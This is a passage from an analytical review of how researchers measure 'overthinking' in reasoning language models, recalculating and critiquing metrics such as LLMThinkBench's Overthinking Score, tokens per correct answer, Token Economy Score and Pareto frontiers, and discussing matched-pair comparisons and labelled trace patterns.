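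Overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

For example, a model might give 10 correct answers out of 16 with no reasoning, 16 after the first 250 tokens of a reasoning trace, and 15 after the full 1,000. The trace's overthinking ratio would be 75%, and its accuracy degradation would be 6.25 percentage points.

Across six open reasoning models from 2025, the average overthinking ratio on MATH500 was 78.8%, but accuracy at the end of the trace was only 1.83 points below its peak. The ratio ranged from 45.4% for GPT-OSS-20B to 92.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average ratio was lower, at 61.4%, but accuracy fell much further from its peak, by 16.98 points. A high share of redundant tokens is therefore not a reliable sign of how much continued reasoning lowers accuracy.

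Even the 1.83 points may overstate the damage, because the calculation uses the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a problem correctly, wherever the cut falls. All 16 answers will be right at any given cut about 44% of the time, so at least one of ten cuts will almost certainly give a perfect score. The peak would then be 100% and the expected final accuracy 95%, an apparent loss of five points even though the model's chance of answering correctly never changed.

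A check in the study confirms that noise inflates both measures. With 4 answers per cut instead of 16, the average ratio across its four groups of benchmarks rises from 64.3% to 74.7%, and the average degradation from 9.03 to 11.07 points. Both figures were still falling as the number of answers increased from 12 to 16, so more answers would probably have reduced them further.

Problems that the model never solves also raise the overthinking ratio. If accuracy is zero at every cut, its earliest maximum is at the start, so the whole trace counts as redundant. This can't explain much of the MATH500 result, because the models solved about 95% of those problems with their full traces, but it matters more on harder tests.

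After each cut, the model can write up to 4,096 tokens and is prompted to reason step by step, so some of the missing working can move into the answer. With no thinking tokens, the six models still solved 69% of MATH500, and visible working in the answers may account for part of that. The 78.8% is a share of the thinking tokens, so total output could not necessarily shrink by the same amount.

Other studies find similar amounts of redundancy. Song, Oh and colleagues, in *ThinkBrake*, treated every sentence boundary as a possible stopping point and chose the best one in hindsight. Average accuracy rose by 8%, and thinking tokens fell by 72%.

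Caldarella and colleagues cut the reasoning trace at each line break and add a short text that opens the box for the final answer, so the model has to respond at once. Their harmful overthinking rate is the share of all problems that the model answers correctly after at least one cut but incorrectly after the full trace.

Most of their experiments use models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text alone. On GPQA, the rate was 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1. On AIME 2025, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, it was 33.3% for both. The AIME percentages are consistent with only 12 or 24 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1, so they may be very imprecise.

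Chance could also inflate the rate. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's traces had about 125 steps on average. A model that keeps changing its answer is likely to reach the right option at some point without having solved the problem. Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24% of solved problems) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), although lucky guesses should be rarer without a list of options. This is some evidence against chance as the explanation, but the free-form questions may have been harder.

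Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify 4,842 harmful traces from the image benchmarks by cause of failure. Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any combination of model and benchmark, and they often made up less than 10% of cases. Most failures came from misreading the image or from faulty logic. Simple sums leave little room for either, so this kind of harm may be less common in elementary arithmetic, but none of the tests covered it.

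### When checking is reasonable

The main objection to all of these measures is that they rely on the answer key, which the model doesn't have. If the model has low confidence in its answer, checking may be sensible even though most checks change nothing.

How sensible depends on the problem. Let p be the probability that the model's current answer is right, r the probability that a check corrects a wrong answer, and b the probability that it spoils a right one. The expected change in accuracy from one check is:

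(1 − p) · r − p · b

If p is 92%, r is 50% and b is 1%, a check raises accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points. A second check with the same r and b would add only about 1.5, because the answer is now more likely to be right. For 2 + 3, where p is practically 100%, even the first check can't raise accuracy noticeably. Although these values are only illustrative, they show why the objection can justify a check or two on a word problem but not 12 more solutions to a one-digit sum.

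Chen and colleagues offer evidence that many of the checks are poor. A check that follows the same steps as an earlier solution may well repeat its mistake, and the second solution often repeats the strategy of the first. The third more often uses a new one, but from the fourth onwards, the share of solutions with a new strategy is 11.5% lower than for the third.

But their own process efficiency figures weaken this argument. Across the three test sets, between 62% and 71% of the reasoning models' tokens belonged to solutions with a new strategy. Part of that share is automatic, because the first solution always counts as new. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution took up about 39% of the tokens and its process efficiency was 66.5%, which implies that slightly less than half of the remaining text belonged to solutions with a new strategy rather than repeating an earlier one.

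Novelty is also a weak indicator of whether a check was worthwhile. Converting 2 and 3 to Roman numerals counts as a new strategy but serves no purpose. Adding a list of 64 numbers a second time is a reasonable way to catch a skipped number, even though it counts as repetition.

A better test is a stopping rule that works without the answer key. *TERMINATOR*, which is separate from Pu and colleagues' similarly named work, reports that the point at which a model first reaches its final answer is often predictable. A stopping rule trained on those points shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average across four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The rule detects when the model has reached the answer it will eventually give, whether that answer is right or wrong.

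Stopping rules that work without knowing the correct answers still fall well short of what is possible in hindsight. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* calculates that its six models could match their full accuracy with 14.2% of their thinking tokens if every trace stopped at its best point. A separate token cap for each problem, chosen with the same knowledge, would require 35.0%. Three published methods that had to decide without the answers all did worse than the corresponding ideal. The right stopping point is hard to set in advance because two traces from the same model on the same problem differed by an average of 20 percentage points in their overthinking ratio.

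A crude stopping rule can also remove useful corrections. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image-reasoning models once the answer stayed the same for two consecutive steps. This shortened the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. The harmful overthinking rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, possibly because the rule stopped some models just before they would have returned to the right answer.

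## The Overthinking Score and other ways to combine accuracy with length

Models often rank differently on accuracy than on length, so several researchers have combined the two in a single number. LLMThinkBench uses the Overthinking Score, which runs from 0 to 1. Despite the name, a higher score is better, because it means a model is accurate, concise or both.

Srivastava and colleagues first convert length into a measure they call token efficiency:

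E = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

T is the model's average number of output tokens per response. T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest averages for any model on any task in the comparison. Token efficiency is therefore 1 at the shortest average and 0 at the longest. The score is the harmonic mean of token efficiency and accuracy, A, which is also written as a fraction:

Score = 2AE / (A + E)

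Srivastava and colleagues do not give T_min and T_max, so we estimated them from the published scores. Setting T_min to 5 tokens and T_max to 7,890 reproduces 32 of the 39 scores in the main results to within 0.001. The recalculations below use these fitted values unless stated otherwise.

For Phi-4, with an accuracy of 78.92% and an average of 378.6 tokens, the calculation is:

E = 1 − (378.6 − 5) / (7,890 − 5) = 0.953

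Score = 2 × 0.789 × 0.953 / (0.789 + 0.953) = 0.863

Phi-4-reasoning has an accuracy of 72.23% but averages 6,066.2 tokens, which gives it a token efficiency of only 0.231. Its Overthinking Score comes to 0.350, close to the published 0.352.

Srivastava and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it penalises imbalance more than the arithmetic mean (half the sum) or the geometric mean (the square root of the product). The top two rows below are their examples, and the remaining rows apply the same three formulas to the Phi-4 models.

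| Case | Accuracy | Token efficiency | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect but very long | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.722 | 0.231 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

With an arithmetic mean, a model that answers everything correctly but at enormous length would score almost as well as the balanced one. The harmonic mean prevents this, but it treats accuracy and brevity as equally important. Llama-3.1-8B is right 48.84% of the time and averages 366 tokens, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning is right 70.16% of the time and averages 3,172. Both score 0.646, although few people would consider a model that is wrong about half the time as good as a slower, more accurate one.

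A weighted version of the formula can favour accuracy:

Weighted score = (1 + β²)AE / (β²A + E)

With β = 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.54 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores 0.68. Srivastava and colleagues rejected this weighted version because β would be arbitrary and need to be set for each use. But the unweighted score sets β = 1, which is no less arbitrary.

The score also puts an implicit price on accuracy. By differentiating the formula, one can find how many extra tokens would cancel out a gain of one percentage point:

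Tokens per point = 0.01 × (T_max − T_min) × (E/A)²

This is about 115 tokens for Phi-4 but only about 8 for Phi-4-reasoning, so Phi-4-reasoning's score would fall if it became one point more accurate by writing 10 more tokens per response. It is hard to see why a correct answer should count for so much less in a wordier model.

Length hardly affects the score among models that answer briefly. The 30 models in the main results that average fewer than 500 tokens all have a token efficiency between 0.945 and 0.990, so their scores mostly reflect accuracy. The score mainly separates models with long traces from the rest. Srivastava and colleagues report a correlation of −0.67 between reasoning training and the Overthinking Score. Because the formula penalises length, a negative correlation is expected and is not independent evidence that reasoning training is harmful.

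### Errors in the mathematics

Srivastava and colleagues state that the score can never exceed the smaller of accuracy and token efficiency. Their own example contradicts this. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% token efficiency scores 0.18, which is more than 0.10. A harmonic mean always lies between its two inputs, and the correct limits are:

min(A, E) ≤ Score < 2 × min(A, E)

The mistake is in a step of the proof that replaces the larger input with the smaller one. This can only lower the score, so the inequality in that step points the wrong way.

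They also claim that, of all symmetric, homogeneous means, the harmonic mean penalises imbalance the most. That is false too. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to a family called power means:

M_p = ((A^p + E^p) / 2)^(1/p)

The arithmetic mean is the power mean with p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean has p = −1. Lower values of p penalise imbalance more. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.1, p = −2 gives 0.14, and the result approaches 0.10 as p falls further.

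Neither error affects the calculation of the score, and the score has most of the other properties that Srivastava and colleagues list. It stays between 0 and 1, treats its two inputs alike and rises when either one improves. But the harmonic mean is one of many ways to penalise imbalance, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it.

### Scores that do not fit the formula

Phi-4-reasoning's score is within 0.002 of the recalculated value. Six other models in the main results differ by more:

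| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.52% | 3,607.6 | 0.727 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.13% | 2,845.9 | 0.668 | 0.727 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 35.82% | 89.4 | 0.566 | 0.526 |
| Phi-3-medium-4k | 43.47% | 189.3 | 0.543 | 0.602 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 40.76% | 140.0 | 0.568 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.43% | 397.1 | 0.656 | 0.667 |

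The two Qwen3 scores fit the formula almost exactly if they are swapped. If they were published the wrong way round, the larger model did better on this measure. Srivastava and colleagues, however, use the pair as an example of their finding that mid-sized models often balance accuracy and length best, and they recommend Qwen3-14B to users. A second table also puts Qwen3-14B ahead, by 0.725 to 0.627, but those scores do not fit the formula with the same endpoints either.

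The Phi-3-mini-128k score is impossible whatever the endpoints. With an accuracy of 35.82%, the score can be at most 2 × 0.3582 / 1.3582 = 0.527, even with a perfect token efficiency of 1. Averaging per-task scores would not explain the excess, because it can only give the same result or a lower one. GPT-5's published score of 0.989 at medium effort is also slightly too high, since the maximum for an accuracy that rounds to 97% is 0.987.

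Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.840 in the main results and 0.591 in a table on quantisation, a technique that stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Both entries are for the uncompressed model, with the same accuracy and token count. According to a note, both tables use the same endpoints and scores may differ slightly, but a gap of 0.249 is more than slight. A score of 0.591 would require a T_max of about 660 tokens, but nine of the models average more than 2,800.

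The scores for responses capped at 1,024 tokens are also inconsistent. Under the cap, Phi-4-reasoning-plus was less accurate than Phi-4-reasoning and used more tokens, yet its score is higher (0.141 against 0.107). No single pair of endpoints can produce that order. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the low scores as a severe imbalance between accuracy and efficiency. With the fitted endpoints, however, the cap would raise Phi-4-reasoning's score from 0.35 to 0.66, because the reduction in tokens outweighs a drop of almost 19 points in accuracy.

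These problems affect the scores but not the accuracy and token averages used to calculate them. Anyone using the benchmark to choose a model would do better to start from those averages.

### How the choice of models changes the score

A model's Overthinking Score can change without any change in its output, because T_min and T_max depend on which other models are in the comparison. For example, adding a model that averaged 32,000 tokens on one task would raise Phi-4-reasoning's token efficiency from 0.23 to 0.81 and its score from 0.35 to 0.76.

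Removing models can have an even larger effect. The table below shows the results when the comparison includes only the 30 models that average fewer than 500 tokens. Averages for individual tasks are not available, so the recalculation uses the lowest and highest overall averages among those models, 89.4 and 432.3 tokens, as endpoints.

| Model | Score among all models | Score among short-answer models |
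|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.930 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.863 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.836 | 0.68 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite moves from last of the three to first because the 113 tokens separating it from GPT-4.1-mini make up a third of the token range among the short-answer models, but a negligible part of the range among all the models.

After a reviewer raised this concern, Srivastava and colleagues tested the ranking by removing each of the five models with the longest outputs and the five with the shortest, one at a time, and recalculating the other models' scores. The new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87 with the original, which means that about 6.5% of model pairs changed order. Models moved by 1.3 places on average, and no score in the top 20 changed by more than 0.006. The researchers also tried separate endpoints for each task, which gave a correlation of 0.89.

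These tests show that the ranking does not depend heavily on any one model, but they keep the same general range of lengths. Removing Phi-4-reasoning still leaves Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which averages 6,781 tokens, and the separate endpoints for each task still come from the same set of models. Neither test shows what would happen if the comparison included only concise models, or only newer reasoning models with much shorter traces.

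One of the published examples is also wrong. Srivastava and colleagues say that Phi-4-reasoning has the longest output and that removing it lowers GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.930 to 0.924. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus writes more, and with it still in the comparison, GPT-4.1-mini's score cannot fall below about 0.926.

### Correct answers per token

One way to avoid this dependence is to divide accuracy by length. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should take token use into account. Their benchmark covers reasoning and programming, and measures efficiency by the number of generated tokens, which does not depend on hardware. *The Reasoning Tax* describes their metric, Per-Token Intelligence, as accuracy divided by the number of generated tokens.

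Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the same ratio in a convenient unit, the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

E₀ = 1000 × accuracy / average tokens

The result is 2.08 for Phi-4 and 0.12 for Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4 therefore gives about 17.5 times as many correct answers per token, and this ratio doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

Kaiser and colleagues calculate the ratio from totals for the whole test instead of averaging a separate ratio for each problem. Suppose a model gets one problem right in 10 tokens and another wrong after 990. The totals give a ratio of 1 correct answer per 1,000 tokens. The separate ratios are 100 and 0 per 1,000 tokens, which average 50, so one short success would make the model look 50 times as efficient.

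Even when calculated from totals, the ratio can favor models whose answers are short and usually wrong. Phi-3-mini-128k, with 36% accuracy, gives 4.0 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1-mini, with 90% accuracy, gives 2.7. GPT-4.1-mini has a much higher Overthinking Score. The ratio is useful only if wasted tokens are the only harm from a wrong answer, or if the models have similar accuracy.

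Tokens also cost different amounts to generate. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, estimates the computation per correct answer as

Cost per correct answer = 2 × N × average tokens / accuracy

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. By this formula, Qwen2.5-72B needs about 65 trillion arithmetic operations per correct answer on LLMThinkBench's tasks, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning needs about 34 trillion. Phi-4-mini-reasoning writes more than nine times as much but has only 3.8 billion parameters.

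DatologyAI notes that the formula omits attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the length, so the estimate is most likely to be too low for long traces. Token count is also an imprecise guide to speed. DatologyAI cites an OckBench result in which 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with similar accuracy differed by up to a factor of 3.3 in tokens and 5 in response time.

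### Accuracy gained by reasoning

A user deciding whether to switch on reasoning needs to know how much accuracy it adds and at what cost. *The Reasoning Tax* measures this with a Token Economy Score, which compares a reasoning model, r, with a baseline that does not reason, b:

Token Economy Score = (Acc_r − Acc_b) / (Tok_r / Tok_b)

The numerator is the accuracy gain in percentage points, and the denominator is the factor by which the reasoning model increases token use. A five-point gain for five times as many tokens scores 1. *The Reasoning Tax* treats this score as the break-even point, but describes it as a convention that users can adjust to how much they value accuracy.

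For the larger Phi-4 pair, the calculation is (72.23 − 78.92) / 16.0 = −0.42. Anything at or below zero counts as wasteful or harmful. The smaller pair gives a different result:

| Measure | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.92% | 72.23% | 54.55% | 70.16% |
| Average tokens | 379 | 6,066 | 292 | 3,172 |
| Overthinking Score | 0.863 | 0.352 | 0.697 | 0.646 |
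| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 2.08 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 0.22 |
| Token Economy Score | baseline | −0.42 | baseline | 1.44 |

Phi-4 is more accurate than Phi-4-reasoning and gives shorter answers, so all three measures favour it, as any sensible measure would. The measures disagree about the smaller models. The Overthinking Score and the number of correct answers per token both favour Phi-4-mini, but by the Token Economy Score, which is 1.44, the additional reasoning is worth the extra tokens.

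The trade-off is easier to judge without the scores. Phi-4-mini-reasoning gets about 16 more problems right in every hundred and uses roughly 18,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. That may be worthwhile if an error would have serious consequences, but not if the user can check the answer with a calculator.

The Token Economy Score depends heavily on the baseline. *The Reasoning Tax* normally compares models from the same family, but where no such pair exists, it uses the most accurate model without reasoning as the baseline. In LLMThinkBench's main results, using GPT-4.1-mini as that baseline would lower Phi-4-mini-reasoning's score from 1.44 to −2.08. The positive score is relevant to whether reasoning training benefits this small model, and the negative one to whether a user with access to GPT-4.1-mini should choose the small model instead.

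The score also improves with extra tokens when reasoning lowers accuracy. If Phi-4-reasoning used twice as many tokens and made the same number of errors, its score would rise from −0.42 to −0.21, because a larger denominator brings a negative number closer to zero. Negative scores can therefore show that reasoning did not help, but they cannot be used to rank how wasteful it was.

High baseline accuracy causes another problem on easy arithmetic. A model that is already right 97% of the time can gain at most three points, so it cannot reach the break-even score if reasoning more than triples its tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* acknowledges this limitation and leaves to future work a version that adjusts for how much accuracy can still improve.

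### Separating the causes of inefficiency

A low number of correct answers per token can have several causes. A model may run out of tokens before it answers, finish with a wrong answer, or reach the right one at great length. Kaiser and colleagues separate these by splitting accuracy into two parts:

E₀ = 1000 × r_ctx × r_logic / average tokens

r_ctx is the share of responses that finish within the token limit, and r_logic is the share of finished responses that are correct. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the gap between two models is exactly the sum of contributions from completion, correctness and length.

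Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles in which a model has to track changes to people's attributes. Two of the results show why the separation is useful:

| Model | Correct per 1,000 tokens | Responses finished | Correct when finished | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.053 | 100% | 21% | 3,949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.052 | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |

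Qwen3-1.7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost equally efficient by the overall ratio, but they fail in different ways. Qwen3-1.7B always finishes but is usually wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly always right when it finishes, but it often reaches the 32,768-token limit, which includes the prompt. A higher limit or shorter traces might help Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would do little for Qwen3-1.7B.

Srivastava and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the length limit, so only a simpler division is possible for the Phi-4 pair:

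ln(2.08 / 0.12) ≈ ln(6,066 / 379) + ln(78.92 / 72.23)

With unrounded figures, this is 2.86 = 2.77 + 0.09, so length accounts for 97% of the gap and accuracy for 3%. These percentages do not measure practical importance. A fall of almost seven points in accuracy may matter more to a user than the difference in token use.

The method can also allow for the size of each problem. Kaiser and colleagues divide the number of tokens by a measure of the work required, W, to get what they call verbalisation overhead. For the word problems in GSM8K, W is the number of steps in the reference solution. Average length then has three factors:

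Average tokens = average W × average overhead × κ

The factor κ (kappa) shows whether overhead changes with problem size. Suppose a model uses 100 tokens on a one-step problem and 300 on a five-step problem. Its overhead is 100 tokens per step on the short problem and 60 on the long one, an average of 80. The average problem has three steps and the average response has 200 tokens, so κ = 200 / (3 × 80) = 0.83. A value below 1 means the model uses fewer tokens per step on larger problems.

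This would suit LLMThinkBench, whose lists run from 8 to 64 numbers. A long response to a 64-number sum could reflect the length of the list, but a high overhead on 8-number lists would suggest that the model writes too much per step. The published averages combine all list lengths, so readers cannot use them to distinguish these possibilities.

For tests with no natural unit of work, Kaiser and colleagues rank a set of reference models by efficiency and instead use the length of the response from the highest-ranked model that solved the problem. Like the Overthinking Score, this measure depends on which models are in the set, but they tested that dependence more severely. They removed the top one, three or five reference models, and separately used a random half of the models as references for the other half. When they removed the top models, the rank correlation for average overhead never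 fell below 0.98 on GSM8K, but it fell as low as 0.77 on CogniLoad.

Efficiency may also be a more consistent trait of a model than accuracy. Across 14 open models, the correlation between rankings on CogniLoad and GSM8K was 0.88 for correct answers per token and 0.59 for accuracy. These figures are imprecise with only 14 models, but they suggest that a model that is wordy on logic puzzles will probably be wordy on arithmetic too.

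None of these measures shows whether a long trace repeats itself. To check for repetition, Kaiser and colleagues run visible traces through a standard compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. On CogniLoad, Phi-4-reasoning's traces shrank to about 14% of their original size, and the 12 models with visible traces ranged from 5% to 26%. The test does not distinguish a useful second check from pointless restatement.

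### Plotting accuracy against length

Another option is to keep accuracy and length separate and plot each model as a point, with one measure on each axis. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Srivastava and colleagues define this frontier as a complement to their score, and Du and colleagues use the same kind of plot.

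In LLMThinkBench's main results, seven of the 39 models are on the frontier:

| Model | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 89 | 35.82% |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 140 | 40.76% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 186 | 55.18% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 216 | 73.33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 251 | 75.43% |
| GPT-4o | 291 | 87.56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 329 | 90.23% |

The other 32 models all overthink by Srivastava and colleagues' formal definition, because for each of them another model gives shorter answers and is at least as accurate. The 32 include Phi-4 and many other models with short answers, so being off the frontier is weak evidence of wasteful reasoning.

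The frontier also depends on which models are compared. If a user can run only open models, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B all join the frontier, because the closed models that dominated them are excluded.

However, adding or removing other models can change how two models compare on the Overthinking Score but not on the plot. Phi-4 dominates Phi-4-reasoning whichever other models are included. Choosing between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B involves a trade-off, since the smaller model is 2.4 points more accurate but writes about 760 more tokens per answer. The plot leaves that choice to the user, and reading it does not require working out which published score belongs to which model.

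## How reasoning models compare with shorter-answering models

In LLMThinkBench's results, models that write long traces are more accurate on average. Srivastava and colleagues tested 53 models, 14 of which are compressed copies of Qwen2.5 models. Of the remaining 39, nine are reasoning models, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Microsoft's Phi-4 family. Those nine average 74.1% accuracy with 3,879 tokens per answer, while the other 30 average 56.7% with 290 tokens.

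These averages are a poor guide to what reasoning adds, because the 30 include many small and older models. The one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, for example, scored 16%. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the 30, scored 90.2% with 329 tokens, while the top reasoning model in the group, Qwen3-14B, scored 86.5% with 3,608. Among open models, however, Qwen3 reasoning models take the first four places. The four-billion-parameter one scored 81.9%, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B at 75.4%.

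### Matched pairs

A fairer comparison uses matched pairs, meaning two models of similar size and family, one of them trained to write long reasoning traces. Srivastava and colleagues refer to four such pairs but list three:

| Shorter-answering model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | Phi-4-reasoning (April 2025) | 78.9% → 72.2% | 379 → 6,066 | 16.0 |
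| Phi-4-mini (February 2025) | Phi-4-mini-reasoning (April 2025) | 54.6% → 70.2% | 292 → 3,172 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-instruct (September 2024) | Qwen3-14B (April 2025) | 63.7% → 86.5% | 260 → 3,608 | 13.9 |

Token use rose more than tenfold in all three pairs. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points in the larger Phi-4 pair and rose by 15.6 and 22.8 points in the other two.

A fall of 6.7 points across 42,000 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance. Missing answers can't explain most of it either, since the share of responses in the required format fell only from 97.5% to 96.2%. The cause is less clear for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a further-trained version that scored 69.5%. Only 88.9% of its responses were in the required format, so it may have lost points because it left some responses unfinished, rather than because it calculated worse than Phi-4-reasoning.

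Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4 further, so the two models have the same size, architecture and original training text. Comparing them does not isolate the effect of answer length, because the extra training could have made the model worse at plain arithmetic and, separately, more long-winded. The results would then look the same as if longer answers had lowered accuracy, but shortening the traces would not restore the lost accuracy.

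The Qwen pair is a much looser match. Srivastava and colleagues write that reasoning training is the only difference within each pair, but Alibaba also pretrained Qwen3 from scratch on more text, which may account for some of the 22.8 points. Qwen3 also scores higher at all five other sizes compared, from about half a billion to 32 billion parameters, by between 11 and 36 points. The improvement from one generation to the next is therefore very hard to doubt, but its cause remains uncertain.

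BeyondBench has a more closely matched pair, two variants of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Srivastava and colleagues tested on their easy tasks. The variant tuned to follow instructions scored 91.9% with 647 tokens, and the variant tuned to think at length scored 90.5% with 2,052. When both models come from the same generation, the large accuracy gain from reasoning training disappears, and the ratio of token use falls to about three to one.

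That result is some evidence that much of Qwen3's advantage over Qwen2.5 doesn't depend on very long traces. But 647 tokens is two and a half times what Qwen2.5-32B used, so the shorter-answering variant probably writes out a good deal of working too. BeyondBench also isn't an independent check on LLMThinkBench, because the average token counts in the two benchmarks agree to the first decimal place for many open models, which would be very unlikely in separate runs.

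### Where "18 times more tokens" comes from

Srivastava and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning models generate "18× more tokens" and sometimes achieve lower accuracy. The number comes from a single comparison, between Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which averaged 6,781 tokens, and Phi-4, which averaged 379, a ratio of 17.9. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the longest outputs of the nine reasoning models.

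Across all 39 models, the reasoning models averaged 3,879 tokens and the others averaged 290, a ratio of about 13. This ratio depends heavily on the mix of models, since two families supply all nine reasoning models. The paper also includes a 24-fold increase for Qwen3-14B, but that is measured against Qwen2.5-14B before any instruction tuning, when it averaged 149 tokens. Ordinary instruction tuning alone raised that average to 260.

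Only two of the nine reasoning models, both 14-billion-parameter versions of Phi-4, scored below their shorter-answering counterparts. Phi-4-mini-reasoning and all six Qwen3 models scored above theirs. The paper's conclusion goes further than its abstract by describing models trained for long chains of reasoning as typically using 18 times as many tokens "while losing accuracy". There is good evidence that these 2025 models use many more tokens, but not that they typically lose accuracy.

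### A division worked four ways

Srivastava and colleagues use 846 ÷ 18 to show what the extra tokens contain. Phi-4 wrote the answer, 47, almost at once, while Phi-4-reasoning began with long division. 18 goes into 84 four times, leaving 12. Bringing down the 6 makes 126, which is 7 × 18, so the answer is 47.

The model then checked the result in three ways:

- It multiplied back: 40 × 18 = 720 and 7 × 18 = 126, which add up to 846.
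- It factorised both numbers: 846 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 47 and 18 = 2 × 3 × 3, so cancelling leaves 47.
- It estimated: 900 ÷ 20 = 45, which is close to 47.

The multiplication is a good check because it would expose a mistake anywhere in the division. Once the multiplication has confirmed the answer, the factorisation adds nothing. The estimate is an even weaker check because it is too rough to distinguish 47 from 46. It would have been more useful at the start, to catch a badly misplaced digit.

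Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning both answered the division problem correctly. Phi-4 reportedly used 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456, although the same counts appear beside another division problem. The printed Phi-4-reasoning trace is presumably abridged, because it has only about 300 characters, far too few for 1,456 tokens.

### What the long traces contain

To find out how common such checking is, Srivastava and colleagues labelled about 5,000 responses by hand, from 12 reasoning models and 12 standard ones. They gave each long trace the label of its dominant pattern, choosing from five:

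- **Redundant verification** means checking an answer again after a check has already succeeded, as in the division example.
- **Self-contradiction** means doubting a correct result. In one example, o3-mini correctly found that 89 was the largest of five numbers, wondered whether it might be 45, and started again.
- **Irrelevant exploration** covers mathematics that the problem doesn't need. Asked whether 17 is prime, o3 settled the matter by trial division and went on to Wilson's theorem.
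- **Failure to stop** covers malfunctions. Qwen3-4B found the mode of six numbers and then printed the letter "n" more than 900 times.
- **Useful decomposition** means splitting a problem into steps that a reader can check. Phi-4-reasoning sorted eight numbers by ordering the negative and positive ones separately.

The results by family were:

| Models | Useful decomposition | Redundant verification | Irrelevant exploration | Self-contradiction | Failure to stop |
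|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 16% | 41% | 22% | 18% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 24% | 35% | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 38% | 18% | 22% | 2% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 29% | 24% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 21% | 10% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 40% | 19% | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Phi-4 | 89% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 85% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 0% |

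Redundant verification is the most common pattern in the open reasoning models. This is consistent with an automated analysis in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, which covered a wider range of problems than simple arithmetic and did not rely on anyone's judgement of what was useful. The strongest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, used over half its tokens to re-check, rephrase or re-derive an answer it had already reached.

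The exact percentages deserve less trust. In the main text, Srivastava and colleagues put useful decomposition at about 11% of long traces, but the lowest figure for any family is 16%, so no weighted average of the rows could be 11%. They also warn that rows may not add up to 100% because some traces counted under two patterns, yet all six rows for reasoning models add up to exactly 100%. They don't report how often annotators agreed, which matters because whether a check is sensible or redundant is a matter of opinion.

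It is also unclear how anyone could have labelled the closed models. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and an average GPT-5 answer has only about 20 visible tokens, too few to contain a loop of self-contradiction. The o3 response about the number 17 reportedly ran to 3,847 tokens at high effort, although o3 averaged 56 at that setting.

The annotators may have used the summaries that providers supply instead of the full traces. A summary would tend to drop repetition, and the three closed families do have less redundant verification and more useful decomposition than the open reasoning models. Srivastava and colleagues do not explain where these traces came from, so the differences between open and closed models in the table may reflect what the annotators could see.

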